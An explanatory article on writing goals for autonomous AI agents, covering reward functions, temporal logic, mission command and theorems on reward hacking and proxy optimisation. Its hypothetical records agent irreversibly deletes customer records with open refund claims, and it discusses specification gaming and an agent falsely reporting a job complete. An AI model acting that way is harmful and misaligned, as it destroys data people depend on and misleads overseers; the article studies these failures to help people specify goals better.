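# Giving autonomous AI agents goals and knowing whether they act correctly

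## What it means to give an AI agent a mission

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as searching a database, running code or moving a robot's arm, to reach a goal. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation that wants something done. A mission is a task, with limits and a standard of success, that the principal gives the agent to complete largely on its own. The specification is the mission as written down before the work starts. Because its writer cannot foresee everything the agent will meet, the specification may omit or misstate things that matter, and an agent that works alone for hours will still act on it.

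The problem predates current AI agents. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that people who start a machine too fast to interrupt should first make sure that the purpose they give it is the one they want and not "a colorful imitation of it". In one of his examples, a bottle factory run for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), gave the problem its modern form as the "agent alignment problem" of how to create agents that behave as their user intends. They chose intentions as the standard because only intentions distinguish a welcome surprise, such as a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended, from an unwelcome one, such as exploiting a bug in a simulator.

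### One instruction, worked through

Suppose a manager at a mail-order company tells an agent to "clean up the old customer records by Friday" and leaves it to work unsupervised. The agent can read and change the customer database. It takes "old" to mean customers who have bought nothing for three years and "clean up" to mean delete, and within hours it has deleted all 20,000 of their records. A week later the manager finds that 400 of them belonged to customers with open refund claims, which the company can no longer answer. The manager had wanted a smaller database before a change of software, and never thought to mention keeping the open claims because it was so obvious.

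The intended goal here is a smaller database with the live business intact, the specification is one line of English, and the behaviour is 20,000 deletions. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) call these levels the ideal, design and revealed specifications, respectively, and illustrate them with a robot that has to move a mug. The designer wants the mug moved soon, with nothing broken, and writes a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness and wrong placement. The robot's behaviour may match neither the designer's intention nor the formula. One reason they give for the mismatch is that a system may encounter situations its designer did not foresee, as happened with the refund claims.

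Engineers have separate names for checking the two gaps. Validation checks that the specification captures the intended goal, and verification checks that the behaviour meets the specification. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* describes verification as proof that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation as proof that it serves its intended purpose in its intended environment. NASA's *Product Validation* adds that systems sometimes pass verification and fail validation. The records agent passed verification, at least on its own reading of the instruction, because no old records remain and it finished four days early, but it failed validation. If it had lost its connection after 17,000 records and reported the job complete, its behaviour would have been at fault, however good or bad the instruction was. Two faults can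 also cancel out. If a bug had stopped the agent from deleting records with claims, the manager would have been happy even though the agent had failed to meet its specification.

It is not always clear which gap a fault belongs to. *SWE-055*, a NASA handbook page on validating software requirements, cites the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter spacecraft, whose ground software supplied data in English units when the interface documentation called for metric. NASA treats this as a validation failure because nobody caught that the requirements and the interface documentation disagreed. An engineer who took the interface documentation as the specification would call it a verification failure. The same dispute can arise over an agent whose instructions are split between a message and a company handbook.

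NASA recommends validating requirements before anyone builds on them, for example through prototypes, reviews and walking through test cases with the people concerned. The manager could ask the agent to show a random sample of 20 records it plans to delete. Since 2% of the old records have open claims, the sample has about a one in three chance ($1 - 0.98^{20}$) of including at least one, and the manager would still have to notice it.

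### Three ways to write the mission down

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical scores. At each step the agent is in a state, meaning everything about the situation that bears on what happens next: here, the contents of the database and the hours left until Friday. It takes an action, such as deleting a record or opening a claims file. A reward function gives a number to each step, and training pushes the agent toward behaviour with the highest expected return. The return from step $t$ onward is the discounted sum of the rewards:

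$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

$R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. A reward that arrives $k$ steps after $R_{t+1}$ is multiplied by $\gamma^k$.

Suppose the manager's company sets a reward of +1 for each old record deleted, with $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent that deletes one record per step earns a return of about 100. An agent that uses a step to check for an open claim before each deletion earns a reward only every second step, so its return is about 50, even if it finds no claims and both agents leave the same database behind. The careless agent gets twice the return purely because of discounting. With $\gamma = 1$, both agents would earn 20,000, one for each record deleted.

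A penalty can fix this if it is large enough. Suppose the agent loses $p$ points for deleting a record with an open claim, instead of earning one. With claims on 2% of the records, the careless agent's expected return falls to $98 - 2p$, while the careful agent, which skips those records, gets about 49. Checking gives the higher return only if $p$ is larger than about 25. The manager has probably never considered whether one lost claim outweighs 25 useful deletions, but the reward function has to include a specific penalty.

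A reward function can express that 19,000 deletions are better than 10,000, and it can handle chance because the agent maximises its average reward. But anything its author forgets adds nothing to the reward, and the agent may also collect the reward in a way that defeats its purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. A reward function can express a requirement about order, such as "write to the customer before deleting the record", only if the state includes whether the letter was sent. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes one way to do this with a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks which events have happened and assigns rewards accordingly.

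Temporal logic is a formal language built for requirements over time. In the account by Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, it starts from statements that are simply true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is in the lab". Linear temporal logic, the most common version, combines them with operators, of which these matter most:

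- $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$, "always": $\varphi$ holds now and at every later moment.
- $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$, "eventually": $\varphi$ holds now or at some later moment.
- $\varphi\ \mathbf{U}\ \psi$, "until": $\psi$ holds now or at some later moment, and $\varphi$ holds at every moment before that.

"Always" typically serves for safety properties and "eventually" for liveness properties, which *An introduction to model checking* glosses as "nothing bad ever happens" and "something good happens eventually". Its example of liveness is a lift that sooner or later serves every request. For the customer records one might write:

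$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\mathit{deletesClaim}\ \wedge\ (\neg\mathit{deletes}\ \mathbf{U}\ \mathit{backup})\ \wedge\ \mathbf{F}\,\mathit{noOldRecords}$$

In linear temporal logic, we can require that the agent never deletes a record with an open claim, that it deletes nothing until a backup exists, and that eventually no old records remain. The Friday deadline is left out because the logic represents the order of events but not how much time passes between them. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, so $\mathbf{F}_{\le 104}$ would mean "within 104 hours", roughly the time from Monday morning to Friday afternoon.

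The formula also contains a contradiction. Some old records have open claims, and while those claims stay open, the agent cannot both keep these records and get rid of every old one. Given a model of the database, a program can detect this conflict before the agent acts, since such problems are generally decidable for linear temporal logic, as Tumova and colleagues note. The manager then has to resolve it. A reward function that included the same two concerns would have traded one off against the other without anyone being told.

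Temporal logic formulas do not measure partial success. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts reward functions, which yield an expected discounted sum of rewards, with formulas, which give each run a 1 or a 0. If a formula requires an agent to remove 20,000 records, removing 19,999 scores 0, the same as removing none. Some extensions partly address this, including signal temporal logic, which can measure how far a trajectory is from breaking a requirement. Unlike reward machines, however, temporal logic can express duties that never end, such as answering every future request.

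Formulas are also easy to get wrong. In an example from Tumova and colleagues, a robot must avoid a floor coated with epoxy, but the printed formula is $\neg\mathbf{G}\,\mathit{epoxy}$, "not always on the epoxy". A robot would satisfy that by being off the epoxy just once. The intended formula is $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\mathit{epoxy}$, "always not on the epoxy". If specialists can swap two symbols in a tutorial, a manager is unlikely to do better. The logic also doesn't define "old", so someone still has to tie *noOldRecords* to fields in the database.

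The manager can write an instruction in plain language in ten seconds. It can also include a reason ("we are changing software next week") or a request to use judgement, which have no obvious place in the formal notations. But plain language relies heavily on the reader's interpretation. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the UK Highway Code, under which a driver who has overtaken should return to the left as soon as possible without cutting in. People can follow this rule because they spend much of their driving lessons on special cases, and the driving test checks whether they interpret the rules in the same way. The manager and the agent have had no such lessons, so "clean up" could mean delete, archive, merge duplicates or correct addresses. A longer instruction ("archive every record with no purchase for three years,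 except those with open claims") removes most of these doubts but raises smaller ones, such as whether a returned parcel counts as a purchase.

Principals can combine the forms. Tumova and colleagues mention programs that use language models to translate plain sentences into temporal logic, some with guarantees that the translation is correct. Even a correct translation doesn't guarantee that the original sentence describes what the manager wants.

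### Not knowing the facts and not knowing the wish

An agent can be uncertain about the world or about what its principal wants. When it reaches a record with a refund claim, it may not know whether the claim is still open, but it can find out by checking the claims file. Even if it knows the claim is open, it may not know whether the manager, its principal, wants the record kept, and checking the file won't settle that.

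Leike and colleagues include the difference in their definition of the problem. They describe the agent's surroundings as a standard decision problem without the reward function, so the right policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) is "not determined by the environment alone". For example, two companies could own identical databases, but one might want to erase lapsed customers' records for privacy while the other wants to send those customers an offer. An agent that knew every fact about both databases still wouldn't know what to do with either.

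In practice the two kinds overlap. A retention policy in a shared folder is a fact about the world, and reading it tells the agent something about what the company wants. New facts can also raise new questions about wishes: the agent has nothing to be unsure about until it finds the first refund claim. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe delivery drones that face shifting winds and other aircraft. Better sensing and learning help with these, but it is harder to specify what a drone should do once conditions go beyond its training. More data about the wind will not answer that question. Somebody has to decide, and the agent can either infer the decision or ask for it.

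### Why the principal cannot just correct each step

If a manager approved every deletion, the agent would not need much of a specification. But checking 20,000 records at 15 seconds each would take about 83 hours, or two working weeks, and the job is due in five days. Leike and colleagues similarly argue that feedback on every interaction is usually impractical in training, where an agent may need weeks of play to learn one Atari game. They propose that the user judge some outcomes and that a model trained on those judgements supply the rewards for the rest. This relies on their assumption that people often find it easier to evaluate a result than to produce it, which is plausible for a backup or a report. But when the agent deletes a claim, the user can evaluate the result only after the claim is gone.

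Wiener counted the difference in speed between people and machines among the chief causes of danger. Human control works by feedback, so a person has to notice what is happening, understand it and then act, and a fast machine may finish before the person can do so. At five deletions a second, for example, the records agent needs 67 minutes to finish. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work, and an off switch is of little use to someone who does not know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because the body sends no signals about its position.

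A more modest plan is to have the agent stop only before steps that nobody can undo, which might cut 20,000 interruptions to two or three. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) argues for dialogue between user and agent throughout the work, partly so that the user can correct misconceptions before irrevocable actions. The plan depends on the agent recognising which steps are irreversible. For example, a company may be able to restore a deleted record from last night's backup, but only until it overwrites that backup on Wednesday. Unless the agent can find out about the overwrite for itself, the manager has to mention it in the original instruction.

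## Theories of why a written goal leaves things out

When people delegate work to each other, their written agreements also leave things out. Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not settle what the parties should do in every situation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, list some ordinary reasons: the parties make mistakes, they cannot enforce some terms, and thinking through and drafting the rest costs too much. Designers of reward functions face similar problems with mistakes, things that are hard to measure and the cost of engineering.

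No one could write a complete contract even for the customer records. If thirty yes-or-no facts about a record could affect whether the manager wants it kept, the contract would have to cover $2^{30}$ combinations, or just over a billion, for a job that involves 20,000 records.

### How people fill the gaps in a contract

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, argue that contracts between people work despite their gaps because culture and law supply the missing terms. Suppose the manager had given the records job to a temporary clerk, who finds an open refund claim. The instruction doesn't cover it, but the clerk knows that shops owe people refunds, that colleagues would be furious if the record were deleted, and that a judge would not accept "you told me to clean up" as an excuse. So the clerk keeps the record or asks. An agent trained on a reward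 of +1 per deletion has no such background to draw on, because only the formula affects its score. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI that can connect an incomplete instruction to the norms and laws around it, as the clerk does.

This explains well why short instructions usually work between people. For them to work with an agent, the agent must both know the norms and act on them. A language model trained on a great deal of text about refunds probably knows the relevant norms, but human experience suggests that acting on them is harder. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of universities that reward good grades in the hope that students will learn, and get organised cheating. The cheating students lived under the same culture and law as everyone else, and presumably knew what the university was hoping for.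 Kerr called such incentives "the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B", and Goodhart and Campbell observed similar gaming of the measures used in public policy.

### Orders that state a purpose

Armies have had to solve a version of this problem because a general cannot supervise every step of a battle. In mission command, an officer states an operation's purpose and intended end state, provides resources and a time limit, and leaves the method to the subordinate. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces the approach to the Prussian *Auftragstaktik*, which grew out of the realisation that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Under American field regulations from 1905, an order should contain everything beyond the subordinate's own authority and nothing more. If the officer writing it cannot fully foresee the circumstances, the order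 should stress the object and "leave open the means to be employed". This advice would also suit someone writing instructions for an AI agent.

The manager's instruction, rewritten this way, might be, "We are changing software next week and need a smaller database. The business has to carry on as before. Finish by Friday." The manager still hasn't thought of refund claims, but an agent that finds one can now reason that a company that can't answer its refund claims is not carrying on as before.

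The U.S. Army says mission command requires competent commanders and subordinates, mutual trust and shared understanding. The Prussian version also needed a common approach to operations and training in independent decisions, and all of this took decades to build. The historian David Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, dates its start to an 1858 royal order against superiors intervening too early. The army did not commit to the principle in its field manual until 1888, and its officers kept arguing about it after that. General Stephen Townsend has admitted, in an article from Joint Base Langley-Eustis, that many American soldiers still find the idea "confusing or insincere". An AI agent's training may substitute for some of an officer's training, but the agent's manager took no part in it and doesn't know what the agent learned.

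A subordinate with this much freedom will sometimes have to disobey. Stahel retells a Prussian prince's story in which a general rebukes a staff officer for calmly carrying out an order. The general says the king made him a staff officer so that he would know when not to obey. Hadfield-Menell models a similar situation formally, with a robot that takes orders from a person. The robot can do better than the person would only by deviating from the orders. But if its model of the person's preferences omits something the person cares about, the robot will always have some chance of choosing a worse action, however long the two work together.

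Military critics have found that people can also use a stated purpose to excuse too much. According to Stahel, by the Second World War senior German commanders often pursued their own operations on the pretext that their orders were "to destroy the enemy", even when this contradicted the intent of those orders. He and the historian Marco Sigg blame ambition, rivalry and an aggressive command culture. Lower-ranking soldiers acted independently less often than is commonly believed, and a German training document from 1944 gave the proportions as "Deviation from the order 5%, adherence to it 95%". Even without ambition, an AI agent could make the generals' mistake and use "We need a smaller database" to justify almost any deletion if it gave too little weight to the sentence after it.

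Lythgoe (2020), in *Beyond Auftragstaktik*, describes a problem that affects even loyal subordinates. A commander and subordinate agree on what to do because they expect events to unfold in the same way. As events depart from those expectations, their shared understanding decays, and nobody may notice. Lythgoe, a US Army officer, cites Israel's 1956 campaign, in which brigades fought almost independently on little more than mission orders. Some succeeded, but they failed to support one another and often fired on their own side. In 1967, Israel coordinated its brigades more closely and won decisively. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two wars differed in many ways besides command.

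Lythgoe's remedy is a repeating cycle in which the commander coordinates with as little control as the situation allows, passes on the intent, lets subordinates act, and uses their reports to coordinate again. He insists that asking for reports is not micromanagement. For an agent that works for hours, I would emphasize purpose less and reporting more. One message on Monday saying that 2% of the old records have open claims would have let the manager correct the instruction.

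### Not yet knowing which text is right

An agent can know every relevant fact and still be unsure what its principal wants. So can the principal, who then doesn't know what goal to write. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call this specification uncertainty, and they call uncertainty about facts empirical uncertainty. They assume that a designer could, given enough time, write down their own preferences as a program in a language such as Python, but doesn't know beforehand which program it would be. They represent this uncertainty as a probability distribution over what the true reward function, $r^*$, might be.

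Suppose the manager has to choose between deleting customer records after three years without a purchase and after three years without any contact. The manager may know exactly how many records each rule would remove and still think the two rules equally likely to seem right after a day's thought. Working through some cases would help the manager decide.

The distribution describes the designer's uncertainty, whereas many earlier models use a distribution to describe the agent's. Marklund and colleagues model the designer's uncertainty because the designer usually gives the agent its starting beliefs. Those beliefs are part of the design, so they are a poor standard for judging that design.

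A correct specification may not always exist. The manager surely wanted to keep the refund claims and just never wrote it down. But the manager may have no preference about whether a returned parcel counts as a purchase until someone asks, and the answer might depend on how they ask. In that case, writing the specification partly creates the preference, and the assumption that more time would reveal a fixed $r^*$ is an idealisation.

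### Poor results and catastrophic ones

A gap in a specification may do almost no harm, or it may ruin the company. Theoretical work often compares an agent with the best possible policy, but an agent can fall well short of that and still be useful. The worst possible policy is also a poor comparison, because it describes a capable agent that sets out to do harm, whereas the usual worry is harm as a by-product. Marklund and colleagues propose two other reference points.

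Baseline value, $V^{\emptyset}$, is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. Anything below it is detrimental. Orthogonal value, $V^{\perp}$, is the expected return from a course of events unrelated to the principal's preferences. Formally, it is the value of a random trajectory that is independent of $r^*$ and has the simplest distribution, meaning the one that the shortest program can describe. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

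$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

At $\eta = 0$, the condition requires only that the agent be no better than having no agent. At $\eta = 1$, the agent has removed everything that made the world better for its principal than an arbitrary world would be.

Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a toy world, a 48-by-48 grid with a good square to seek and a bad square to avoid. People have already brought the world fairly close to the good square and keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting point and 3.7 from further human progress. The orthogonal value is 0, because a square chosen without regard to anyone's preferences is as likely to be near the bad square as the good one. An agent with an expected return of 7 would therefore be detrimental but only about 0.1-catastrophic, while one with an expected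 return of 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic.

Their other example is a player who has spent a long time building a city in the game Minecraft. Very short programs can describe a world of random blocks or one of nothing but air, and neither contains a city. Both outcomes are far worse than leaving the player alone, but far better than the worst case, which for a designer with a phobia might be a city where every building looks like a giant spider. The argument is informal, and Marklund and colleagues concede that one could contrive a programming language in which the ideal city is the simplest thing to describe.

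Because the definition uses expected values, it does not distinguish a small chance of disaster from a certain small loss, though the difference would matter to a manager choosing between agents. An agent with a 1% chance of falling all the way to the orthogonal value, and otherwise no effect, counts as 0.01-catastrophic. So does an agent that is certain to lose 1% of the gap.

### What optimisation does to things the proxy omits

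Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model how an incomplete goal can lead to large losses. They represent a state of the world as a list of $L$ attributes that the principal values, and true utility $U$ rises with each of them. The attributes compete for resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute $i$ also has a minimum value, $b_i$. The principal gives the robot a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the robot increases the proxy as far as it can.

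If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could get a higher score by lowering it slightly and spending the freed resources on an attribute that counts toward the score, so the process would not have settled.

Suppose there are 12 units to share among three goods, and the true value is the sum of the square roots of the three quantities. Square roots give diminishing returns: the first unit of a good adds 1 point, and the fourth adds only about 0.27. The proxy is the same sum without the third good. Starting with everything in the third good and moving units evenly to the other two gives these results:

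| Quantities of the three goods | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 12) | 0 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2, 8) | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| (5, 5, 2) | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| (6, 6, 0) | 4.9 | 4.9 |

At first, the true value rises with the proxy. After (4, 4, 4), the best possible allocation, each further increase in the proxy lowers the true value. The final step to (6, 6, 0) raises the proxy to its maximum of 4.9 and lowers the true value to 4.9. A principal who watched only the proxy would see it rise throughout.

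The loss here is modest, and (6, 6, 0) is still better than the starting point. The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives two conditions for unlimited loss. First, for every level of utility $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ must be compact (here, closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a sufficiently low minimum value. Then, for any $u$, however low, fully optimising the proxy brings true utility down to $u$ or below. The first condition is also necessary. Without it, the robot can fully optimise some incomplete proxy without this guaranteed loss, however low the attributes' minimum values are.

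Without the floor, the third good could go into debt, and the damage would be unlimited unless the debt were limited. If each unit of debt frees one unit for the other goods and lowers the true value by one point, the robot can reach (12, 12, −12), with a proxy of 6.9 and a true value of −5.1. If it can borrow more, it reaches (50, 50, −88), where the proxy is 14.1 and the true value is −73.9.

Diminishing returns matter just as much. If the true value were the plain sum of the quantities, (6, 6, 0) would be worth 12, the same as (4, 4, 4), and neglecting the third good would do no harm. Neglect can also do harm without diminishing returns, if each further unit of a good uses up more resources than the last. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of a content recommender, the principal values the plain sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but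 their squares can total at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, worth 20. Putting everything into the two that are easiest to measure gives about 7.1 of each, worth about 14.1.

The published review summary from NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, raises doubts about how well the results apply to real systems and how transparent the conditions are. One reviewer's rough paraphrase of the theorem was that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists. This fairly describes the floor condition but understates the first result, which is that competition for resources pushes the agent toward the bad region even though nothing in its goal refers to that region.

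### Mentioning everything is not enough either

A proxy can include everything the principal values and still go wrong. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sort faulty proxies into three types. A misweighted proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance, as when the company sets too small a penalty for deleting a refund claim. A proxy with the wrong ontology substitutes a different concept for the intended one, such as treating anyone who has bought nothing for three years as no longer a customer. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right thing over too narrow a domain, for example by counting complaints from only one of the company's regions.

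Misweighting can be fairly harmless when returns diminish. If the proxy in the example gives the third good half its proper weight, the robot chooses about (5.3, 5.3, 1.3), for a true value of 5.8. The robot loses 0.2 points this way, compared with 1.1 when the proxy omits the good, so including the third good matters more here than weighting it correctly.

But this doesn't always hold. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a small reward for reaching an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step toward the real one. Suppose the company gives its agent 1 point for each batch of records it finishes and 0.05 points for each step it spends making a backup. If a batch takes more than 20 steps, the agent earns more on average by making backups forever than by finishing batches. The company added the backup reward to make the specification more complete, but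 it leads the agent to stop processing records.

### When a higher score can mean a worse result

All of these examples depend on particular numbers. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask a more general question: when can a principal be sure that raising the proxy will never lower the true reward? Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

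$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

This means that the two functions rank the two policies in opposite orders, with no tie under either function. If no two policies meet this condition, the pair of functions is unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Switching from one choice of rooms to another then never raises the proxy score while lowering the number of rooms cleaned.

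The proxy is no longer safe once policies can involve chance. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic every day, which scores 1 point a day on both the proxy and the owner's count. Another cleans the kitchen every day and the bedroom with a 90% chance each day, which scores an average of 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the owner's count. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, even though the second is better by the owner's count.

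Skalse and colleagues prove a theorem about stochastic policies, which choose actions with set probabilities, in any environment with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all such policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case. Neither exception helps a principal who wants a simpler goal, because an identical ranking keeps every distinction the original goal made between policies, and a trivial reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy over another.

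The proof is easiest for policies that can remember the past. It assumes that two non-trivial reward functions never strictly disagree, which implies that some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. These two policies can be mixed by tossing a weighted coin at the start, then following the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise. Any other policy $\pi$ has the same true return as the mixture with some weight $\alpha$, and the same proxy return as the mixture with some weight $\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, a mixture with a weight between them beats $\pi$ under one function and loses to it under the other, which is a strict disagreement. So $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must be equal for every policy, and the two functions rank all policies alike. Skalse and colleagues need a different proof for policies that look only at the current state. That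 proof uses the fact that expected return is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state.

The theorem also holds for the set of policies that come close to the maximum reward and for the set of nearly deterministic policies. If the set of policies is finite, such as the set of all deterministic policies, useful unhackable proxies exist for any true reward. But the principal still has to find one, and agents built on language models usually choose their outputs partly at random.

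### How far these results reach

The hackability theorem needs only very weak assumptions, but it also has a weak conclusion. It shows that the proxy ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round, not that training is likely to move from the better policy to the worse. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, since it counts disagreements that are harmless in practice. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it doesn't matter if its reward function undervalues doing so. The definition also ignores the size of the disagreement. Marklund and colleagues point out that a hackable proxy may therefore produce a policy that is beneficial, detrimental or catastrophic. For example, a robot that cleans only the attic still leaves the house cleaner than it was.

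Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a much stronger conclusion, but they have to assume diminishing returns, very low minimum values for whatever the goal omits, and an optimiser that never stops. Trained systems do game their rewards, so the danger is real, but neither theorem predicts how often this will happen or how much harm it will do. Both also assume that the agent treats the proxy as the goal itself rather than as evidence about the goal, which would pose a different problem.

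Limited optimisation would help in the example with three goods. A robot that stopped at (4, 4, 4) would reach the best allocation, and one that stopped anywhere between (2, 2, 8) and (5, 5, 2) would do well. It is difficult to know when to stop because the proxy keeps rising past the best allocation, so somebody has to check the third good.

Side constraints take less work. If the principal adds a rule that the third good must never fall below 1 unit, the robot ends at (5.5, 5.5, 1), with a true value of 5.7. A minimum of 3 units raises the true value to almost 6. Temporal logic suits this kind of rule well, and the minimum can be a rough estimate. But the principal has to know that the third good needs protecting, and may overlook it, as the manager overlooked refund claims.

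Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that leaves all unmentioned attributes unchanged. If the principal sets the proxy to match true utility with those attributes held fixed, every gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. But the robot can do less. Starting from (1, 3, 8), it can only even out the first two goods, which gives (2, 2, 8) and raises the true value from 5.6 to 5.7. It is also hard to leave a large, unknown set of things unchanged. The records agent, for example, can't delete anything without changing something that the manager never mentioned.

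Their other remedy is to let the principal change the proxy as the work proceeds. In the worst case this doesn't help, because a robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted good for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe response is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces other goods only to get more of the goods the proxy counts. The principal can then guarantee an improvement by having the proxy count whatever matters most at the moment, as long as the robot moves slowly enough for the proxy to be updated in time. In the table, the first two goods are the right ones to count only until (4, 4, 4).

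Combining both remedies works best. In each round the principal tells the robot to trade only between the good where an extra unit matters most and the good where it matters least, and to leave the other goods unchanged. Starting from (1, 3, 8), the first round gives (4.5, 3, 4.5), worth 5.97, and the second gives (3.75, 3.75, 4.5), worth 5.99. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best possible state.

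That guarantee depends on a principal who can see every attribute, knows how much each one currently matters, and can move resources back after a mistake. The manager could not meet the last condition because the refund claims had been deleted.

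## Theories of inferring the real goal and deciding when to ask

Even an incomplete goal is evidence of what the person who wrote it wants. When someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. An agent can likewise infer what its principal probably wanted from the goal they wrote and the situations they had in mind when writing it, instead of simply maximising the written goal.

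### A reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to reward functions. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She pictures only dirt and grass, so her reward function doesn't properly account for lava. A robot that follows it literally may drive into the lava.

Inverse reward design is the problem of inferring the true reward function from the written one. Each route $\xi$ has a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as how many squares of each terrain it crosses, and its reward is the weighted sum $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. Alice's true weights are $w^*$, and the weights she writes are $\tilde w$. The method assumes that she tends to write weights that produce good behaviour in the environment she has in mind, $\tilde M$:

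$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\, {w^*}^{\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature list of the routes a robot would take in $\tilde M$ if it followed $\tilde w$. The number $\beta$ measures Alice's skill. At $\beta = 0$ she picks weights at random, and at high values she almost always picks weights that work well. Bayes' rule then gives the agent's posterior, its belief about the true weights after seeing what Alice wrote:

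$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\!\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the prior, the agent's belief about $w$ before it sees Alice's reward function. $\tilde Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over all the reward functions Alice could have written. Without it, the agent would favour weights that give every route a high reward, whichever reward function Alice chose.

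Suppose the penalty for crossing a square of dirt is 1 point. The penalty for grass is either 1 or 3 points a square, and the robot initially considers these equally likely. The penalty for lava is either 1 or 50, and the robot gives the higher penalty a prior probability of only 2%. On Alice's map, the robot can reach the target by crossing either 6 squares of dirt or 3 squares of grass. Alice can choose among four reward functions, one for each combination of penalties. She sets grass at 3 and leaves lava at 1, so the robot takes the dirt route.

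If grass really costs 3, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −9. If grass really costs 1, the grass route is worth −3. Two of the four reward functions lead to each route, so with $\beta = 1$ the chance that Alice would write what she wrote is

$$\frac{e^{-6}}{2e^{-6}+2e^{-9}} \approx 0.476 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{e^{-6}}{2e^{-6}+2e^{-3}} \approx 0.024$$

respectively. The agent therefore becomes 95% sure that grass costs 3. But its belief about lava stays at 2%, because neither route crosses any and the cost of lava makes no difference to either fraction. Alice's "1" for lava tells the agent nothing.

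The robot then gets a new map, where the direct route crosses 2 squares of lava and 2 of dirt, and a detour crosses 8 squares of dirt. On a literal reading, every square has a penalty of 1, so the direct route totals 4 and the detour 8. If each lava square has a penalty of 50 instead, the direct route totals 102.

Even knowing this, a robot that maximises expected reward takes the direct route. It loses an average of 1.98 points per lava square, so the expected loss on the direct route is about 6 points, compared with 8 on the detour. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, maximising expected reward over a distribution of reward functions gives the same behaviour as maximising their mean. They instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, and it takes the detour.

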